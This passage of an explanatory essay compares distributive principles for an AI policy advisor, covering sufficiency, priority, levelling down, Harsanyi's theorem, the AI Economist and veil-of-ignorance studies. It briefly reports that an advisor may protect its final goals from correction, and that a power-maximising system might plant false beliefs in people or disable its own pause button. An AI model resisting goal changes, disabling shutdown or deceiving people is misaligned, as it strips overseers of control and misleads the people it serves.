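The third view is sufficiency. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt argued in 1987 that what matters morally is that everyone has enough, not that everyone has the same. An advisor could apply this by minimising the total shortfall below some threshold and breaking ties in favour of the larger sum. The table sets the threshold at 40.

| Well-being of the three people | Sum | Equality score | Priority score | Shortfall below 40 |
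|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9, 64, 144 | 217 | 42.3 | 23.0 | 31 |
| 36, 64, 100 | 200 | 52.4 | 24.0 | 4 |
| 40, 40, 110 | 190 | 47.8 | 23.1 | 0 |
| 55, 55, 55 | 165 | 55.0 | 22.2 | 0 |

The first outcome ranks highest by the sum, the second by the priority score, the third by the sufficiency rule and the fourth by the equality score. The numbers represent well-being, so they already reflect that extra money does less good for the rich.

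Equality and priority are easy to confuse because both favour gains for the worse off. Parfit compares the priority view to breathing at high altitude. People high on a mountain find it harder to breathe, but would find it just as hard if nobody were lower down. Similarly, under the priority score, how much a person's gain counts depends only on that person's own level. Suppose one of three people is at 36 and another is at 64. Under the priority score, a small gain for the first counts a third more than the same gain for the second, whatever the third person's level. Under the equality score, it counts two thirds more if the third person is at 100, and three times as much if the third person is at 20.

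Parfit accepts that equality is still only a means on the priority view, but it is a more secure means than in the utilitarian argument. The utilitarian argument relies on a dollar doing more good for a poor person, which is an empirical claim with exceptions. The priority view gives more weight to a unit of well-being for someone worse off as part of the goal itself, so no empirical finding can overturn it. This is also why we can't use the Divided World to tell an egalitarian advisor from one that follows the priority view. An advisor that adds up the logarithms of well-being will pick 145 for everyone over 100 for half and 200 for the other half, although the gap between the two halves isn't part of its calculation.

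The sufficiency rule depends heavily on its threshold, and would pick the second outcome if the threshold were 36. It also treats a unit for someone at 10 as no more important than a unit for someone at 39, and above the threshold it works like the plain sum. The priority view, by contrast, can put small benefits for people who are already well off ahead of substantial benefits for others, as Crisp (2003) argues in *Equality, priority, and compassion*. Under the square-root score, for example, raising someone from 81 to 100 matters as much as raising someone else from 100 to 121, even if both have everything they need.

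A designer could combine the two views by giving priority to the worse off below the threshold and using the plain sum above it. Temkin (2003) argues in *Equality, priority or what?* against replacing equality or priority with sufficiency. If undeserved gaps are unfair, they remain unfair even when everyone has enough.

### Levelling down

Suppose a disaster leaves all three people in the first outcome at 9. Nobody gains and two people lose most of what they had, but the inequality is gone. Anyone who thinks inequality is bad in itself has to accept that the result is better in one respect. Parfit calls this the Levelling Down Objection, and many people find the implication absurd.

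Temkin accepts the implication. In his example, half of a population is blind, and the only way to make people equal is to blind the other half. He would not do it, because equality is not all that matters to him, but he thinks it would be fairer, and in that one way better, for everyone to be blind than for only half to be.

Temkin thinks the objection is persuasive because of a false idea, that one situation can't be worse than another in any respect unless it is worse for someone. Many people would find it bad if vicious thugs did as well in life as decent citizens, even if this harmed no one. A policy that changes which people are born can also leave a later generation badly off without being worse for any of them, since they would not otherwise have existed. Following Ingmar Persson, he adds that supporters of the priority view can't easily rely on the idea either. They think the same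 gain improves an outcome more when it goes to someone worse off, so they also believe the value of an outcome depends on more than how much people benefit.

In *Another Defence of the Priority View*, Parfit (2012) replies that the objection doesn't need so general an idea. Someone can think it good to punish wrongdoers even when nobody benefits, and still see nothing good in everyone becoming equally badly off. He thinks the objection has considerable force but is not decisive. People who feel its force may realise that they only ever cared about the people who are worst off, not about equality itself. They could instead hold that equality has value only in some circumstances, such as when somebody gains from it.

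Whether an advisor would ever recommend levelling down depends on how heavily its goal penalises inequality. Suppose the score is average well-being × (1 − k × Gini). With n people, lowering the best-off person's well-being raises the score if k is greater than n/(n − 1), which is 1.5 for three people. In the second outcome, lowering the top person from 100 to 64 reduces the score from 52.4 to 48.4 if k is 1. If k is 2, the same loss raises the score from 38.2 to 42.2, and the advisor would recommend it although nobody benefits. In a large population, the threshold for k is close to 1. A loss never raises the priority score, whatever the size of the population.

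### Harsanyi's theorem

Harsanyi's theorem, which some developers cite as a reason to add up users' utilities, is also an argument against all three alternatives. Mongin and Pivato state it without the requirement that society treat people symmetrically, which leaves three conditions:

1. Each person's preferences between gambles satisfy the axioms of expected utility, the standard theory of rational choice under risk.
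2. Society's preferences satisfy them too.
3. If everyone is indifferent between two gambles, so is society. If some people prefer one gamble and nobody prefers the other, society prefers it too.

It follows that the social value of any gamble is

a₁U₁ + a₂U₂ + … + aₙUₙ + b,

where U₁ to Uₙ are the utilities that represent people's preferences between gambles, the weights a₁ to aₙ are positive, and b is a constant.

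If people rank gambles by their expected well-being, a planner that adds up the square roots of their well-being has to break one of the conditions. Mongin and Pivato give an example with two people and a coin toss. Under the first plan, one person ends up at 9 and the other at 81, depending on the toss. The second plan works the same way with 25 and 64. Each person expects 45 under the first plan and 44.5 under the second, so both prefer the first. But the square roots add up to 12 under the first plan and 13 under the second, so the planner chooses the second.

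Parfit defends overruling people in cases like this. Whichever way the coin lands, someone will be very badly off, and the planner knows this even though it doesn't know who. If it knew who, it would help them, and he thinks not knowing is no reason to withhold that help. His reply is less convincing when the two people would either both do well or both do badly. Parfit still favours the smaller expected benefit in that case, because they would receive it when both are badly off.

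Peter Diamond challenged the second condition with his example of the indivisible good, in which the sum gives no reason to toss a coin. He thought the coin toss was better because it gives the second person a fair chance, and concluded that society's preferences need not satisfy the axioms. Harsanyi answered that a planner should be as rational as anyone else, and that people already owe their positions to a "great lottery of life". Amartya Sen pointed out that Harsanyi, in his first answer, assumed that rationality requires these axioms, which was the point in dispute.

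Diamond's example also raises a difficulty for designers who want equality. In a case by Matthew Adler and Chris Sanchirico, one policy leaves two people at 3 and 1 for certain, and the other tosses a coin to decide who ends up at 4 and who at 0. The total is 4 either way. The first policy gives more equal outcomes and the second gives more equal chances, so a designer who tells an advisor to value equality still has to say which kind.

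Sen's own objection is that the utilities come from choices between gambles, so they reflect people's attitudes to risk. Suppose everyone is cautious and ranks gambles by the expected square root of their well-being. Each person's U is then the square root of their well-being, and with equal weights Harsanyi's sum equals the priority score. The theorem therefore supports a plain sum of well-being only if U measures well-being, which requires a separate argument. Mongin and Pivato add that Sen's point shows only that U and well-being may differ.

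The theorem's conditions are also hard to meet when people disagree about probabilities. Suppose a reform will benefit one of two people by 20 and harm the other by 10, and each is 60 per cent sure of being the winner. Each then expects to gain 8, so both support the reform, but only because they disagree about the facts. An advisor with better evidence has little reason to defer to that kind of agreement. Mongin proved in 1995 that if two people differ in both their utilities and their probabilities, society generally can't satisfy all the conditions. Citizens disagree about how taxes affect growth, so a government can't expect the conditions to hold when it sets tax policy.

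### Whose weights to use

An advisor that accepts Harsanyi's theorem still can't derive the weights from it. Multiplying one person's utility numbers by ten and dividing their weight by ten leaves the weighted total unchanged, so equal weights mean little until someone has decided how to compare one person's utility with another's. Harsanyi acknowledged in 1955 that different observers would choose different weights.

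Designers who use another formula face the same problem when they choose p, k or a threshold. Sen's case of the disabled person shows how much can depend on p. Suppose an advisor divides an income of 90 between a disabled person and another person so as to maximise the power mean of their well-being. Well-being rises with the square root of income, and the disabled person gets half as much well-being as the other from any given income.

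| p | Disabled person gets | Other person gets |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (plain sum) | 18 | 72 |
| 1/2 | 35 | 55 |
| 0 | 45 | 45 |
| −1 | 55 | 35 |
| towards −∞ | approaches 72 | approaches 18 |

A mild priority for the worse off nearly doubles the disabled person's share but still leaves it smaller than the other person's. Sen's principle, which gives the disabled person the larger share, requires a p below 0.

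Designers also have to decide what to equalise. An advisor that looks only at income will neglect people who need expensive equipment or medicine. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two problems with looking at satisfaction instead. The advisor will give extra money to people who have developed a taste for oysters and fine wine, and too little to people who have learned to be content with poor prospects.

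### What changes when the evidence changes

Suppose an advisor's goal is average income multiplied by 1 minus the Gini, and it considers the earlier policy of lowering the Gini from 40 to 39. The second factor rises from 0.60 to 0.61, so the advisor will accept a loss of up to 1.6 per cent of income. Judged by incomes after 20 years, the policy is worthwhile if it slows growth by 0.05 percentage points a year, which leaves incomes about 1 per cent lower, but not if it slows growth by 0.1 points, which leaves them about 2 per cent lower.

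New evidence about growth can therefore reverse the advisor's recommendation by changing how much income must be given up for greater equality. But the advisor values equality whichever estimate is right. If officials found a way to reduce inequality by the same amount with half the loss of income, the advisor would recommend it even on the less favourable estimate. Between two policies with the same total income, it would always choose the more equal one. An advisor with an output goal would do neither. It would also drop fair shares as soon as surveillance could prevent unrest more cheaply, while an advisor that cares directly about distribution would still have a reason to keep them.

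A direct concern can also be hard to correct, because an agent has reason to protect its final goals from change, including a goal with a mistaken k. If a designer sets k too high, the advisor may recommend losses for the best-off people that help nobody. Evidence that the losses help nobody will not change its recommendation, so someone has to be able to change the goal.

An advisor can care about the worse off without knowing what helps them. The AI Economist, the tax planner whose reward included equality, still had to learn who would bear the cost of each tax.

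### Two designs that count distribution

Tacchetti and colleagues describe the AI Economist's simulation, in which artificial workers gather wood and stone, trade them and build houses for income. The more skilled workers end up building and the less skilled ones gathering materials to sell to them. The planner sets the tax rate for each income bracket and shares out the revenue equally. Its reward is productivity (total income) multiplied by equality (1 minus a normalised Gini coefficient).

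The planner learned tax rates like those of an economic theory in which the best rates depend on how incomes are distributed and how strongly people respond to taxes. But taxing the richer workers lowered the price of wood and stone, which reduced the gatherers' incomes. Some workers also learned to avoid tax by moving income from one tax year to another. A planner that ignored these responses could hurt the people it was trying to help. The rates it learns may also not work as well outside the simulation, since real workers may respond differently.

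Multiplying productivity by equality gives no value to an extra dollar for the richest person unless some of it reaches other people. Plan A, with incomes of 10, 10, 10 and 70, scored 10 on the version that uses average income. If the top income rose to 170, the score would still be 10. This happens because normalising the Gini sets k at exactly n/(n − 1), and above that value the planner would gain from levelling down.

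*Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025) proposes that an AI system pursue the total of people's power instead of their income or well-being. Power here means roughly how many different goals a person could achieve, given what they know and how others behave. The system doesn't try to find out which goals people have. Nozick's utility monster gains no advantage from its intense desires, because only the probability of reaching a goal counts, and that cannot exceed 1.

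For each person, the system squares the probability of reaching each possible goal and adds up the squares to get a number X. Squaring makes reliable options count for more. Someone who can choose between two certain outcomes has an X of 2, while someone who can choose only between two coin tosses, with four different possible outcomes in all, has an X of 4 × (1/2)², or 1. At any time, the system tries to minimize the sum of 1/X over all people, which is equivalent to maximizing the power mean of X with p = −1. A further adjustment discourages it from sacrificing people's power now for more power later.

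This formula protects a person from losing their last choice. Cutting someone from two certain options to one adds 1/2 to the sum. Giving extra options to another person who already has two always removes less than 1/2, however many are added, so the system never gains by moving power from the first person to the second. The protection isn't absolute, because raising three other people from two options to four would remove 3/4, and the system would then accept the first person's loss.

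Heitzig and Potham predict that their system would usually divide resources equally between two people. Their one simulation didn't test this, because it had only one robot and one human. In all five training runs, the robot learned to fetch a key, unlock a door and step out of the way, without being told where the human wanted to go. They also warn that the system might give people false beliefs about one another if this helped them reach their goals, and might disable its own pause button if it estimated that it was very helpful.

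### Principles chosen by the public and by developers

Designers could ask the people affected by the formula instead of choosing it themselves, but people tend to favour principles that benefit them. To get round this, John Rawls proposed in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) that people imagine choosing from behind a veil of ignorance, without knowing their class, talents or idea of a good life. He thought they would then allow economic inequalities only if these benefited the worst off. Harsanyi had used a similar device in the 1950s, in which people imagine having an equal chance of being anyone, and concluded that they would maximise average well-being. In the table of four outcomes, someone who looked only at the worst-off person would choose 55 for everyone, while someone who followed Harsanyi's reasoning would choose 9, 64 and 144.

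*Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems with principles of justice* (2023), by Laura Weidinger and colleagues, reports five studies in which 2,508 participants chose a principle for an AI assistant that helped a group harvest trees. Depending on the principle, the assistant would either work mainly in the densest fields, where it could add most to the group's harvest, or help the players with the poorest fields. People who didn't know which field they would have chose to help the worst off more often than people who did know. They also mentioned fairness more often when explaining their choice, and were more likely to stand by it after learning their own position.

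Other experiments with the veil have produced different results. Karen Huang, Joshua Greene and Max Bazerman found in 2019 that it made people more willing to sacrifice one person to save several. In the 1980s, Norman Frohlich and Joe Oppenheimer asked groups to agree on a rule for dividing income before they knew what they would earn. Most groups chose to maximise average income with a guaranteed minimum, which is close to the sufficiency view. Choices behind the veil therefore seem to depend on the decision and the options available. One harvesting game with two options is a weak basis for a national advisor's goal, though it shows that ordinary people can make such choices and explain them.

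Developers' published principles are much less exact than these formulas. In the September 2025 version of its Model Spec, OpenAI treats fairness mainly as consistency, so that people with similar questions get answers of similar quality. It also forbids its models to adopt goals as ends in themselves beyond those that follow from their instructions and the Spec. A model that followed this rule would pursue economic equality only if its instructions called for it.

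Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models includes fairness and equality in a long, unranked list of values to weigh. Anthropic also asks Claude to be even-handed on contested political questions by default. Neither company gives its models a value of p or a threshold, so a government that wanted its advisor to apply one consistently would have to supply it.

### Reporting the trade-off

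An advisor can set out what each option would do and leave people to weigh equality against the total. For the four outcomes in the table, an advisor that used the power mean could report that the first is best if p is above about 0.72, the second if p is between about −1.25 and 0.72, and the fourth if p is lower still. People who disagree about the exact value of p could still agree on the second outcome. A minister who preferred the first would have to explain why raising the worst-off person from 9 to 36 wasn't worth a loss of 44 for someone at 144.

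British officials already do something similar when they show results with and without distributional weights. The method separates disagreements about values from disagreements about facts, and leaves the choice of weights to people voters can remove from office. It would also suit an advisor that has to stay even-handed on contested political questions.

But the advisor would still influence the decision through the options it listed, the studies it relied on and how it measured well-being. If it overestimated how much a tax slows growth, it would overstate how much reducing inequality lowers the total, whether or not it recommended an option. A government could also tell the advisor to leave out the effects on distribution, or read only the column for the total. A law requiring the advisor to publish the full table would make it harder to leave out those effects and let voters notice if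 the government ignored them. The government could still choose an option that didn't help the girl.
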